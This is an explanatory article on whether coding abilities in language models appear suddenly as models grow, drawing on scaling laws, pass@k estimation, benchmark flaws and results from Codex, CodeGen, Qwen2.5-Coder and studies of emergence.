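# Do programming abilities in code language models appear suddenly at a certain size?

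## The question, and how programming ability is measured

A code language model is a neural network that writes computer programs. Like other language models, it takes in some text, computes how likely each possible next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train these models on large collections of public source code, and bigger models generally write better programs. Researchers disagree about whether programming abilities rise steadily as models grow or whether particular abilities stay near zero up to some threshold size and then jump. The answer matters to anyone who wants to predict what a larger model will do before it exists, because they have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

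Size alone does not determine whether a model can program. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of OpenAI model on the same 164 short Python problems, with one attempt at each problem. A general-purpose GPT model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) solved none. Codex, the same kind of model after further training on Python files from the code-hosting site GitHub, solved 2% with 12 million parameters, a thousandth as many.

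The full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did hardly better on a harder set of problems. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 solved 3 of 5,000 problems, while a GPT-2 model with about 0.1 billion parameters solved 20. The smaller model had an advantage because it had trained on GitHub code and thousands of similar problems, while GPT-3 had only two worked examples in its prompt. Still, the result shows that a tiny model could do a little programming once it had seen enough code. Someone who plotted only the GPT models against size would have seen a flat line at zero and might have wrongly concluded that programming needs more than 12 billion parameters.

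### Size, data, compute and loss

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, N. The number of training tokens, D, measures how much text and code the model processes in training. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It grows roughly in proportion to N times D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Models of different sizes that are built and trained in the same way form a model family. Most training happens in a long first stage called pre-training. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples of one kind of task.

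Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts code that it has not seen. Researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token in a held-out file, given the tokens before it, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The loss would be 0 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if it always gave it a probability of 0.5.

Loss falls with size in a very regular way. For the Codex models, Chen and colleagues found that it followed (N / 59.2 million)^−0.13. This is a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, and it makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With this exponent, ten times the parameters cut the loss by about 26%, wherever on the scale one starts. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, brought data into the formula as well. They trained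 117 models on code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.374 / N^0.4853 + 76.0743 / D^0.2983

The constant is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the dataset grows. On three additional training runs that used more compute than the original set, the formula's predictions differed from the measured loss by 1.7% to 3.5%. A more flexible formula's predictions were within about 1%.

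Those three runs, which all had the same compute budget, also show that a bigger model is not always better. A model with 6.37 billion parameters trained on 127 billion tokens reached a loss of 0.2568, while one with 2.27 billion parameters trained on 341 billion tokens reached a lower loss of 0.2538. The exact curve also depends on the programming language. In a paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on one language at a time and found that Python gained the most from added parameters and data, and Rust notably less. Since the best-known tests of programming ability use Python, their results on the effect of size may not carry over unchanged to other languages.

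Loss on held-out code doesn't measure whether a program works. It averages over every token, including comments, indentation and lines that thousands of projects share, while a program either does its job or fails. One wrong variable name among two hundred well-predicted tokens breaks the program but barely changes the average. A correct program also counts as a poor prediction if it uses different names from the human original.

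### What "emergent" asserts

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is the usual source for the idea that abilities appear suddenly. It defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and adds that such abilities could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. In the pattern it describes, performance typically stays near chance up to a critical scale, then rises well above chance. One example is two- and three-digit arithmetic, where the performance of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

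*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), calls this the most widely used definition in the academic literature. It also describes a stricter definition from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, which requires both a jump on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the new behaviour. Benchmark scores can show whether an ability is emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, but not whether such a mechanism exists.

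CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. Taken literally, the definition would cover an ability that grew from nothing in small, even steps. People who use the word usually have three claims in mind, about how sharply an ability appears, whether it can be predicted, and what causes it, and any of these can be true without the others.

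If an ability appears suddenly, performance jumps from near zero to clearly useful over a small range of model size, compute or training time. The onset is the point where performance first rises above zero or chance. Checking for such a jump requires scores from many closely spaced models and a metric that registers weak performance. Wei and colleagues themselves found that, on six tasks, small models' loss on the correct answers was improving even while their scores stayed near chance. Other researchers have since argued that many jumps come from the choice of metric.

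Whether an ability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether it can be predicted. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, so a sharp change need not be a surprise. A gradual change can still surprise people if nobody measured it early. The only real test of predictability is a forecast made before the larger model's results are known.

A further question is whether the ability comes from the number of parameters or from the data, compute or training method. A plot of ability against size cannot separate these causes, because developers tend to increase several of them together. Wei and colleagues plot mainly against compute, and they write that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data may lower it. One of their examples is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, on which Gopher did well at 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla did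 well at 70 billion, with about the same training compute. The contrast between GPT and Codex is also evidence about cause, but it does not show whether ability rises sharply within either family or whether anyone could have predicted the rise.

### Running the program instead of reading it

Researchers find out whether a generated program works by running unit tests, small pieces of code that give the program an input and check its output. In most benchmarks, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem. An older method compares the program's text with a human solution. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words the two texts share.

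BLEU is a poor measure of programming ability. When Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of right and wrong Codex programs for the same problem, the two distributions overlapped heavily. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored slightly higher on the hardest problems (30.2) than GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion (29.3), although GPT-Neo solved almost three times as many problems across the whole collection. BLEU also went up as the problems got harder and the models solved fewer of them. A curve of BLEU against model size might therefore be smooth and still give no information about when models learn to program.

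### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from four benchmarks. HumanEval is the set of 164 problems on which GPT and Codex differed so much. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and the result is checked with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already holds solutions to many published exercises. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) comes from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* by Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021). It has 974 beginner-level tasks, most with a one-sentence description and all with three tests, which the prompt normally includes.

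APPS, the collection on which GPT-3 solved 3 problems, is larger and harder. Hendrycks and colleagues gathered 10,000 problems from practice and contest websites and sorted them into introductory, interview and competition levels. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects instead of exercises. To resolve one, a model must edit the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, so that at least one failing test passes and the tests of existing behaviour keep passing. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

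By late 2026, the best models had nearly reached the top of that scale. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked, and Claude Opus 5 had 97.0% on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) on 1 September. Vals AI, an evaluation company, no longer runs new models on it. The rise from 2% to 97% doesn't show how ability changes with size, because the tasks and the set-up also differ. Claude 2 had to produce its edit from a few retrieved files, while the 2026 models could explore the project and run commands. HumanEval and MBPP are presumably easy for models at this level, and are now useful for measuring small and weak models.

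The best models still fail some tasks in newer benchmarks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 tasks selected for their difficulty. Their median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with an average of 33 in SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest at 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%. These scores include partial credit, unlike SWE-bench pass rates.

Unit tests can fail correct programs and pass wrong ones. When Austin and colleagues wrote tougher tests for 50 MBPP problems, the number their model solved fell from 33 to 29, so about 12% of its apparent successes were not real. The error can be larger for weak models. GPT-Neo passed 18 APPS problems that had only two or three tests, and when Hendrycks and colleagues checked those solutions by hand, nine were wrong. As they note, nine is small relative to the more than 1,600 problems with so few tests, but it is about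 16% of the roughly 56 problems GPT-Neo passed in all. Studies of where an ability first appears rely on scores this low, where a few lucky guesses can be mistaken for its onset.

Other tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed only these would score about 84%. A score of 97% is hard to explain unless the reviewers were too severe or the models had learned the missing details elsewhere. There is some evidence that they had, since every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the published fix or exact details of the task in some cases.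 Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates a lower error rate of 5–10%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the intended replacement, are broken, and withdraws the company's recommendation to use it.

### Counting successes over several attempts

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may fail a problem once and solve it on the next try. Researchers therefore report two numbers. The pass rate is the probability that one generated program passes all the tests of a problem, averaged over problems. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k programs passes. The two can differ widely. In one MBPP experiment with 80 attempts per problem, Austin and colleagues' largest model solved 58.4% of the problems at least once, but only 16.8% of its programs were correct.

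Generating exactly k programs and looking for a success gives a noisy answer. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n (they used 200), count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, not compute. The denominator counts all possible groups of k programs from the n, and the numerator counts the groups that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance that a random group of k has no correct program.

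Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 2 of them pass. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five programs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these include neither correct program. The estimate of pass@5 is then 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, because any five of the ten programs are a fair sample of five attempts. A simpler formula uses the observed pass rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2%, but its estimates are too low on average. For k = 1, both formulas give the observed pass rate, here 20%.

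A larger k, meaning more attempts per problem, makes low pass rates easier to detect. The largest Codex model had a pass rate of only 0.005 on one HumanEval problem, but its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 39%. The number of attempts also sets the resolution of a test, the smallest pass rate it can distinguish from zero. The lowest score above zero on HumanEval is 1 in 164, or 0.6%, with one attempt per problem, and 1 in 32,800 with 200 attempts. Even with 200 attempts, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a given problem will fail every time in about 82% of tests, and will then score the same on that problem as a model with no chance. GPT models of up to about 2.7 billion parameters stayed near 0% on HumanEval even with 100 attempts per problem, so too few attempts do not fully explain their low scores. GPT-Neo, which had some GitHub code in its training data,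 reached 21% with the same number of attempts.

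## Models of increasing size on short programming problems

Codex is useful for finding a threshold because Chen and colleagues trained it at eight sizes, each on the same 100 billion tokens of code. The models' earlier training on ordinary text probably matters little, since models trained from scratch did equally well and only took longer to train.

The table gives HumanEval scores with 1 and 100 attempts per problem. The model sizes are unevenly spaced, so the last column gives each gain over the row above in points per tenfold increase in size.

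| Parameters | pass@1 | pass@100 | Gain in pass@1 per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.00% | 8.58% | – |
| 25 million | 3.21% | 12.89% | 3.8 points |
| 42 million | 5.06% | 15.55% | 8.2 points |
| 85 million | 8.22% | 22.40% | 10.3 points |
| 300 million | 13.17% | 36.27% | 9.0 points |
| 679 million | 16.22% | 40.95% | 8.6 points |
| 2.5 billion | 21.36% | 59.50% | 9.1 points |
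| 12 billion | 28.81% | 72.31% | 10.9 points |

No row has a gain several times larger than those of its neighbours, as a sudden jump would produce. Over longer stretches, which smooth out some of the noise, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters is 7.3 points from 12 to 85 million, 8.9 points from 85 to 679 million, and 10.1 points from 679 million to 12 billion. Small differences between rows mean little because, with only 164 problems, a different selection of equally hard ones could easily move a score of 29% by three points.

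However, the series does not show how the ability first appeared, because the smallest model already scores 2% and any rise from zero to that score happened below 12 million parameters. Growth looks steady when measured in percentage points, but proportionally it was fastest among the smallest models. The score quadrupled between 12 and 85 million parameters and less than doubled between 679 million and 12 billion.

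Loss fell smoothly over the same range. The power law that Chen and colleagues fitted gives a loss of about 1.23 at 12 million parameters and 0.50 at 12 billion, a fall of 59%, while pass@1 rose fourteenfold. They describe both pass@1 and pass@100 as a sigmoid in the logarithm of size, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. The pass@1 scores cover only the lower part of this curve, while the pass@100 scores run through the middle, gaining 16, 21 and 25 points per tenfold increase in size over the same three stretches.

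Other families reach the same scores at very different sizes. GPT-Neo, whose training text was about 8% GitHub code, had a pass@1 of 0.75% with 125 million parameters, 4.79% with 1.3 billion and 6.41% with 2.7 billion. The largest did slightly worse than the Codex model with 85 million parameters. Even if one family had a threshold, it would be at a different size in a family with different training data.

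### Solving a problem once and solving it reliably

Austin and colleagues tested much larger models, with 244 million to 137 billion parameters. These were general-purpose Google models whose training data included web pages with code, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, but did not specifically include source files. Each model wrote 80 programs for each of 500 MBPP problems. The share of problems with at least one correct program rose close to linearly with the logarithm of model size, reached about 60%, and showed no sign of slowing at the largest sizes. Fine-tuning on 374 other MBPP problems added about 10 percentage points at most sizes. On a second benchmark, where models solve mathematical word problems by writing short Python programs, performance also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of size.

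The share of all generated programs that were correct also rose, but less regularly. The two measures respond to different changes in the model. If its chance of solving a problem with one program rises from 1% to 5%, its chance of at least one success in 80 attempts rises from 55% to 98%, while the expected share of correct programs rises by only 4 percentage points. If the chance per program then rises from 5% to 50%, the chance of at least one success hardly changes because it is already near 100%, but the expected share of correct programs rises by 45 points.

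The first measure therefore mostly counts the problems a model can solve at all, while the second mostly reflects how reliably it solves the easier ones. Larger models improved on both, but for many of the problems they solved, only one or two of the 80 programs were correct. Such problems count fully in the first measure but add little to the second. If a model starts to solve a few problems regularly instead of occasionally, the second curve can bend without any change in the first.

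One of the paper's smaller comparisons looks more like a jump. On 100 MBPP problems, the model with 8 billion parameters solved 35% at least once, compared with 48% for the 68-billion model and 63% for the 137-billion model. The shares of generated programs that were correct were 4.5%, 8.0% and 20.8%. On both measures, the last step, which doubled the model's size, brought a larger gain than the previous step, which increased it more than eightfold. The pattern was the same after the researchers reworded unclear problems and corrected faulty tests.

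This is weak evidence for a threshold, since it comes from only three models and 100 problems, and the trend over all 500 problems was close to a straight line. Scores also depended heavily on which worked examples the prompt contained. One set of examples led to solutions for 60% of the problems, while many others did far worse. If a prompt suits one model better than another, the curve will bend at that point for reasons unrelated to size.

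The mistakes changed gradually as well. Even the smallest models wrote syntactically valid Python about 80% of the time, and errors that stop a program from running became much rarer as the models grew. More than 63% of the largest model's failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. A model with a very low pass rate may therefore already have some of the skills needed to write a correct program.

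### What CodeGen's authors mean by "emerges"

Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) write in *CodeGen* that the ability to build a program over several turns "emerges" as models and data grow. They trained a family of models at Salesforce and tested them on 115 problems, each split into at least three instructions. The model writes a piece of code for each instruction, with its earlier pieces as context, and the test checks the output of the combined program.

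Each model went through three stages of training. The first used mostly English text with some code, the second added code in six programming languages, and the third added a large amount of Python. The table gives the average pass rate on the multi-turn problems after each stage.

| Training so far | 350 million | 2.7 billion | 6.1 billion | 16.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly English text | 0.23% | 15.31% | 19.37% | 30.33% |
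| Plus six programming languages | 4.09% | 20.82% | 25.51% | 26.27% |
| Plus more Python | 16.98% | 38.72% | 43.52% | 47.34% |

Nijkamp and colleagues use "emergence" to mean that the models can do something nobody explicitly trained them to do. Nobody deliberately paired descriptions with programs in the training data, although some programmers' comments happen to describe the code that follows. This definition concerns where the ability comes from, so it would still apply if scores rose in small, even steps as the models grew. Wei and colleagues instead call an ability emergent if small models lack it and its appearance in larger models can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones.

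The first row of the table nevertheless looks like a jump, from almost nothing to 15%. The larger of those two models is nearly eight times the size of the smaller, and no size in between was measured, so the rise could be sudden or gradual. On HumanEval, the same two models scored 2.1% and 6.7%, a much smaller rise. The smallest model also reached 17% on the multi-turn problems after further training on code, with no added parameters. Any threshold in the first row would therefore be specific to one combination of training data and benchmark.

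The effect of size on performance also depends on how a problem is presented. When Nijkamp and colleagues merged all the instructions for a problem into one prompt, the smallest Python-trained model's score fell from 17.0% to 5.8%, while the largest model's fell only from 47.3% to 38.7%. On easy problems, merging the instructions made no difference to the two largest models' scores. The largest model did much worse on some problems than the one with 2.7 billion parameters because it took the prompt too literally. In one case, it stored a number as an integer although the instructions specified text.

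### Harder problems

HumanEval and MBPP are easy enough for small models to score above zero. On the contest problems in APPS, even the largest Codex model rarely solved a problem on its first attempt. Chen and colleagues gave it one example of input and output with each problem and let it write up to 1,000 programs for each.

| Attempts per problem | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
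| 1 | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 9.65% | 0.51% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 20.20% | 2.04% | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |

On competition-level problems, about one in 5,000 of the model's programs was correct. If the model had that same chance on every problem, it would solve about 18% of them within 1,000 attempts, but it solved 3.2%. Its successes must therefore have come from a small group of problems on which it had a reasonable chance, while its chance on most of the others was too low to produce a correct program even in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling reveals some ability that a single attempt misses, but it doesn't show whether the model has any ability on the large majority of these problems.

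Some of the failed programs were nearly correct. Counting programs that gave no wrong answer but exceeded the three-second time limit would raise the score after 1,000 attempts from 3.7% to 7.9% at interview level and from 3.2% to 5.9% at competition level. Contest rules rightly reject slow programs, but an all-or-nothing score doesn't distinguish them from programs that give wrong answers.

Rare successes help a user only if the user can pick them out. APPS problems come with three sample tests in their description, so Chen and colleagues discarded every program that failed one of these and chose from the rest. With a single choice per problem, the model scored 22.8%, 2.6% and 3.0% on the three levels. On competition problems, this filtering raised the score from 0.02% to 3.0% without changing the model, a jump as abrupt as many that people attribute to size.

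These results cover only one Codex size, so they don't show how scores change with size. They do suggest that a curve based on single attempts could be misleading here. All eight Codex models would presumably have scored close to zero on competition problems, so the first larger model to solve a few percent would have seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Training on relevant problems matters too. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on APPS, scored 0.57% at interview level with one attempt, four times the score of the 12-billion-parameter Codex model.

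### More recent families

The 117 models from *Scaling Laws for Code* support the Codex finding that loss falls smoothly with size. For each amount of training data, Luo and colleagues found that loss fell steadily as models grew, in nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes. They did not run any programs, so we can't tell from their study whether pass rates rose as steadily. The smooth curves are also weak evidence about sizes far outside the measured range. Luo and colleagues fitted two formulas, both accurate to within about 1% on average for the measured models, but the simpler one predicts that loss will never fall below 0.219, while the more flexible one puts that floor at almost zero.

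Yang and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same 1 trillion tokens and tested four of them by running the programs they wrote for MultiPL-E, a version of HumanEval in other programming languages. The average scores over five languages were 9.8% with 0.5 billion parameters, 17.0% with 1.5 billion, 21.6% with 3 billion and 32.5% with 7 billion. Scores in Python alone rose less evenly, by 2.4 points from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and by 12.2 points from 3 to 7 billion.

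Java started lowest, at 1.9%, and reached 14.6% at the largest size. The researchers trained a second set of models on the same code, but placed each piece next to its translation into another language instead of shuffling the files. The smallest of these models scored 8.2% in Java, more than the 3-billion-parameter model trained on shuffled files. The size at which Java ability appears therefore depends heavily on the order of the training data.

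Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder family extends the range to 32 billion parameters. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes six models, each trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The scores below are for the base models, before any training to follow instructions. BigCodeBench is a newer benchmark with more complex instructions and heavier use of software libraries, and its hard subset is the most difficult test in the table.

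| Parameters | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench, full | BigCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 28.0% | 52.9% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 43.9% | 69.2% | 34.6% | 9.5% |
| 3 billion | 52.4% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 11.5% |
| 7 billion | 61.6% | 76.9% | 45.8% | 16.2% |
| 14 billion | 64.0% | 81.0% | 51.8% | 22.3% |
| 32 billion | 65.9% | 83.0% | 53.6% | 26.4% |

On HumanEval, scores rise by about 29 points for each tenfold increase in model size up to 7 billion parameters, and by only 6 or 7 points after that. For the same six models on the hard subset of BigCodeBench, the gain per tenfold increase grows from 10 points to about 15. Whether progress appears to speed up or slow down at 7 billion parameters therefore depends on how hard the test is. None of the four columns contains a sudden rise from near zero.

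HumanEval scores level off at 66% in this table, but the largest model's size did not prevent it from solving most of the remaining problems. *ExecRepoBench* (2024) reports that it scored 92.7% after instruction training, while the smallest model rose from 28.0% to 61.6%. Among the instruction-trained models, the score increased by only 4.3 points between 7 and 32 billion parameters, as it neared the maximum.

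The smallest base model in the table, a Qwen model, almost matches the largest Codex model, which had 24 times as many parameters and scored 28.8%. But the Qwen model used more compute in its training on code. The number of parameters multiplied by the number of code-training tokens, a rough measure of compute, is about 2.8 × 10^21 for the Qwen model and 1.2 × 10^21 for the Codex model, leaving aside the earlier training of both on general text. Most of the Qwen model's apparent gain in efficiency disappears when the models are plotted against compute instead of size.

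### Limits of comparing sizes

Most model families come in only a few sizes. Codex has eight, Qwen2.5-Coder six and CodeGen four, so a sudden jump between two neighbouring sizes would look the same as a steady rise. With so few points, irregularities are also hard to interpret. In the comparison by Hui and colleagues, the StarCoder2 models scored 60.2% on MBPP with 3 billion parameters, 54.4% with 7 billion and 66.2% with 15 billion. This dip is weak evidence that programming ability declines at 7 billion parameters, and a single unusually large gain is similarly weak evidence that it appears suddenly.

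An average over many problems can also rise smoothly when the pass rates on individual problems jump. Suppose each of the 164 HumanEval problems went from never solved to always solved at a particular model size. If those sizes were spread evenly along a logarithmic scale, the average score would rise in a straight line on that scale, and the table of Codex scores would not show the jumps. Real models differ from this example in that they solve many problems only some of the time. The largest Codex model solved one example problem 90% of the time and another 17%, and Austin and colleagues found many problems with only one or two successes in 80 attempts. But the published averages do not show how quickly the pass rate on a given problem rises as models grow.

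If models of every size get the same amount of training data, as in Codex and Qwen2.5-Coder, the largest may have too little to learn from. In the simpler formula by Luo and colleagues, with 128 billion training tokens, the part of the loss due to limited model size falls from 0.050 at 0.2 billion parameters to 0.012 at 3.8 billion, while the part due to limited data stays at 0.037. Making the 3.8-billion-parameter model infinitely large would reduce the loss by only another 0.012. A curve that flattens under these conditions may reflect the limits of the dataset more than the effect of size.

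Giving larger models more data avoids this problem but changes size and data at the same time. Luo and colleagues estimate that the best ratio of tokens to parameters for code rises with the compute budget, so a developer who followed their advice would increase the data faster than the size. Limited budgets also distort the comparison. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) trained PolyCoder, a family of models with 160 million, 400 million and 2.7 billion parameters, for fewer than half of the usual 320,000 steps because their budget was limited. Loss was still falling when they stopped, and they concluded that the models would benefit from longer training. Scores from such a family partly reflect how fast each model learns, as well as what it could eventually do.

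Model size has become harder to define because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to compute each token. According to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), the Qwen3.5 family ranges from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to one with 397 billion, of which 17 billion are active at a time. It is unclear where the larger model belongs on a size axis. The older DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, and its base version scored 50.0% on HumanEval, below the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model.

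Finally, old benchmarks leak into training data. HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, and copies of their solutions have probably spread across the web. If larger models memorise more of what they read, leaked solutions would raise their scores more, and scores would rise faster with size than ability does. Austin and colleagues found more than half of the solution's lines in their training data for only 32 of the 974 MBPP problems. Hui and colleagues removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words with the test problems, but a reworded problem or a solution with different variable names could pass such a filter. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) describes both benchmarks as saturated and adds LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated contest problems. Researchers can restrict that test to problems published after a model's training data ends.

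## Size comparisons on repair, translation, program execution and misleading code

Besides writing short functions from a description, programmers fix bugs, translate code between languages, and work out what existing code will do. Even small models solved a few HumanEval and MBPP problems, so we can learn little from those benchmarks about how an ability first appears. On some other programming tasks, early models scored close to zero even with billions of parameters, which should make a jump easier to spot.

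### A direct test for emergence

O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, used a fixed rule to look for emergent abilities instead of judging curves by eye. They tested the CodeGen models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters, before their extra training on Python. Each model attempted 100 cases of each task: fixing a bug in a Java method, translating a Java method into C#, and writing a commit message (a short English description of a change to a program).

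The researchers compared each answer's text with a reference answer, without running any code. Exact match counts only identical answers as correct, while BLEU and its variants give partial credit. One variant, CodeBLEU, also compares the structure of the code.

For each combination of task, prompt and metric, they fitted a straight line to the four scores against the number of parameters. They then measured how far the scores lay from the line, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged these distances using both the mean absolute error, which is the plain average, and the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large distances. They called the ability emergent if the average distance was more than 0.10. They had picked this limit in advance because it roughly separated smooth example curves from ones with a jump.

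The table shows the largest errors for each task. In the altered bug-fixing cases, more natural text replaced placeholders such as "STRING_0".

| Task | Largest mean absolute error | Largest root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 0.0453 | 0.0537 |
| Bug fixing, altered cases | 0.0952 | 0.1145 |
| Java to C# | 0.0401 | 0.0442 |
| Commit messages | 0.0015 | 0.0017 |

Only two values exceeded 0.10, both for the same prompt on the altered bug-fixing cases, and both because the largest model's score fell. That model started its answers with a comment and then spread its code over several lines, but only the first line was scored. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of emergent abilities, which they took as support for the view that emergence may be an illusion in software engineering, as in other fields.

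### How large a jump the test could detect

The paper does not work out how large a jump would have exceeded the limit, but a short calculation shows it. Suppose the three smaller models score 0 and the largest scores J. The best-fitting line then predicts −0.154J, 0.005J, 0.236J and 0.913J for the four models. The mean absolute error is 0.120J, which exceeds 0.10 only if J is above 0.83. The root-mean-square error is 0.147J, which exceeds 0.10 only if J is above 0.68. The test would therefore find no emergence by either measure if the three smaller models failed every case and the largest solved 65% of them.

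One of the study's own results confirms the formula. With one bug-fixing prompt, the exact-match scores were 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, and the reported errors were 0.0012 and 0.0015. (A worked example in the paper gives 0.032 for the same scores, but that is an arithmetic slip.)

The test is much more sensitive to jumps at smaller sizes than to a jump at the largest model. That model is so far from the others on the size axis that the fitted line tilts towards its score, which hides most of the jump.

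| Scores, from smallest to largest model | J needed to exceed the limit, mean absolute error | J needed, root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, J, J, J | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0, 0, J, J | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0, 0, J | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The straight line also leads the test to classify some steady improvements as emergent. Scores on short problems often rose linearly with the logarithm of size, which gives a curve when they are plotted against size itself. If a score rose this way from 0 for the smallest CodeGen model to 60% for the largest, the mean absolute error would be 0.103. The test would classify that ability as emergent, even though it would miss a sudden rise to 65%.

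Real CodeGen scores show the same weakness. In CodeGen's original tests, the result most like a sudden jump was the rise from 0.2% to 15.3% between the two smallest models on multi-turn problems. The same calculation on the four scores in that series gives errors of 0.042 and 0.045, both less than half the limit.

The models could hardly do the tasks, which is a more basic problem. No translation matched the reference exactly at any model size, and the best exact-match score on the original bug-fixing cases was 1%. Scores of zero at every size fit a straight line, but a model family would also score zero below the threshold of an emergent ability, so these scores can't show whether an ability grows without a jump or has not yet started to appear. BLEU scores were higher, but a model can score well on BLEU in bug fixing by copying the faulty method, since a fix often changes only a few words.

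O'Brien and colleagues mention several of these limits themselves. They note that their models were smaller than those in which Wei and colleagues mainly saw emergence, which had tens of billions of parameters or more. They tried only a few prompts, and the choice of prompt affected scores more than model size did. Ordinary English instructions worked so badly that they had to phrase the tasks as code comments. Many of the changes in the commit-message task were too long for the models to process. They also say that BLEU and similar metrics may not reflect whether an answer is correct or useful. The study gives good evidence that these four models were bad at the three tasks with these prompts, but very little evidence about whether such abilities appear suddenly.

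### Predicting what a program will do

Another way to test how well a model understands code is to give it a program and an input and ask for the output. Austin and colleagues tried this in 2021 with the reference solutions to the MBPP problems. They tested only their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the ability changes with size.

The model did badly, predicting 16.4% of outputs correctly when given only the code. It reached 28.6% when given an English description and two examples of inputs and outputs instead of the code. With the code and the two examples, it reached 28.8%, the best result for any prompt. The model inferred outputs mostly from the pattern in the examples, and the code added little. Fine-tuning on about 5,000 prediction exercises raised the score from code alone to 20.8%.

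Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, improved these results without a larger model, although the earlier results might have suggested that the ability needed far more than 137 billion parameters. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it has to answer immediately, it can't do more computation for a program with many steps. They therefore trained the model to first write a trace that lists each line of code in the order it runs, followed by the values of the variables after that line. The model can then work through one step at a time and refer back to what it has written.

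The table gives results for the same 137-billion-parameter model on 212 MBPP problems whose traces were short enough to fit. Each problem has three inputs.

| Method and training data | Problems with all three outputs correct | Single outputs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, 374 MBPP problems | 10.3% | 22.0% |
| Trace, 374 MBPP problems | 5.1% | 24.6% |
| Immediate answer, plus 17,000 programs the model wrote | 5.1% | 12.3% |
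| Trace, plus 17,000 programs the model wrote | 17.3% | 35.5% |
| Trace, plus these programs, contest submissions and single-line examples | 26.6% | 46.0% |

With little training data, traces did not clearly help. With 17,000 more programs, accuracy fell for immediate answers but rose sharply with traces. The improvement therefore required both the written steps and enough examples of them, but no extra parameters.

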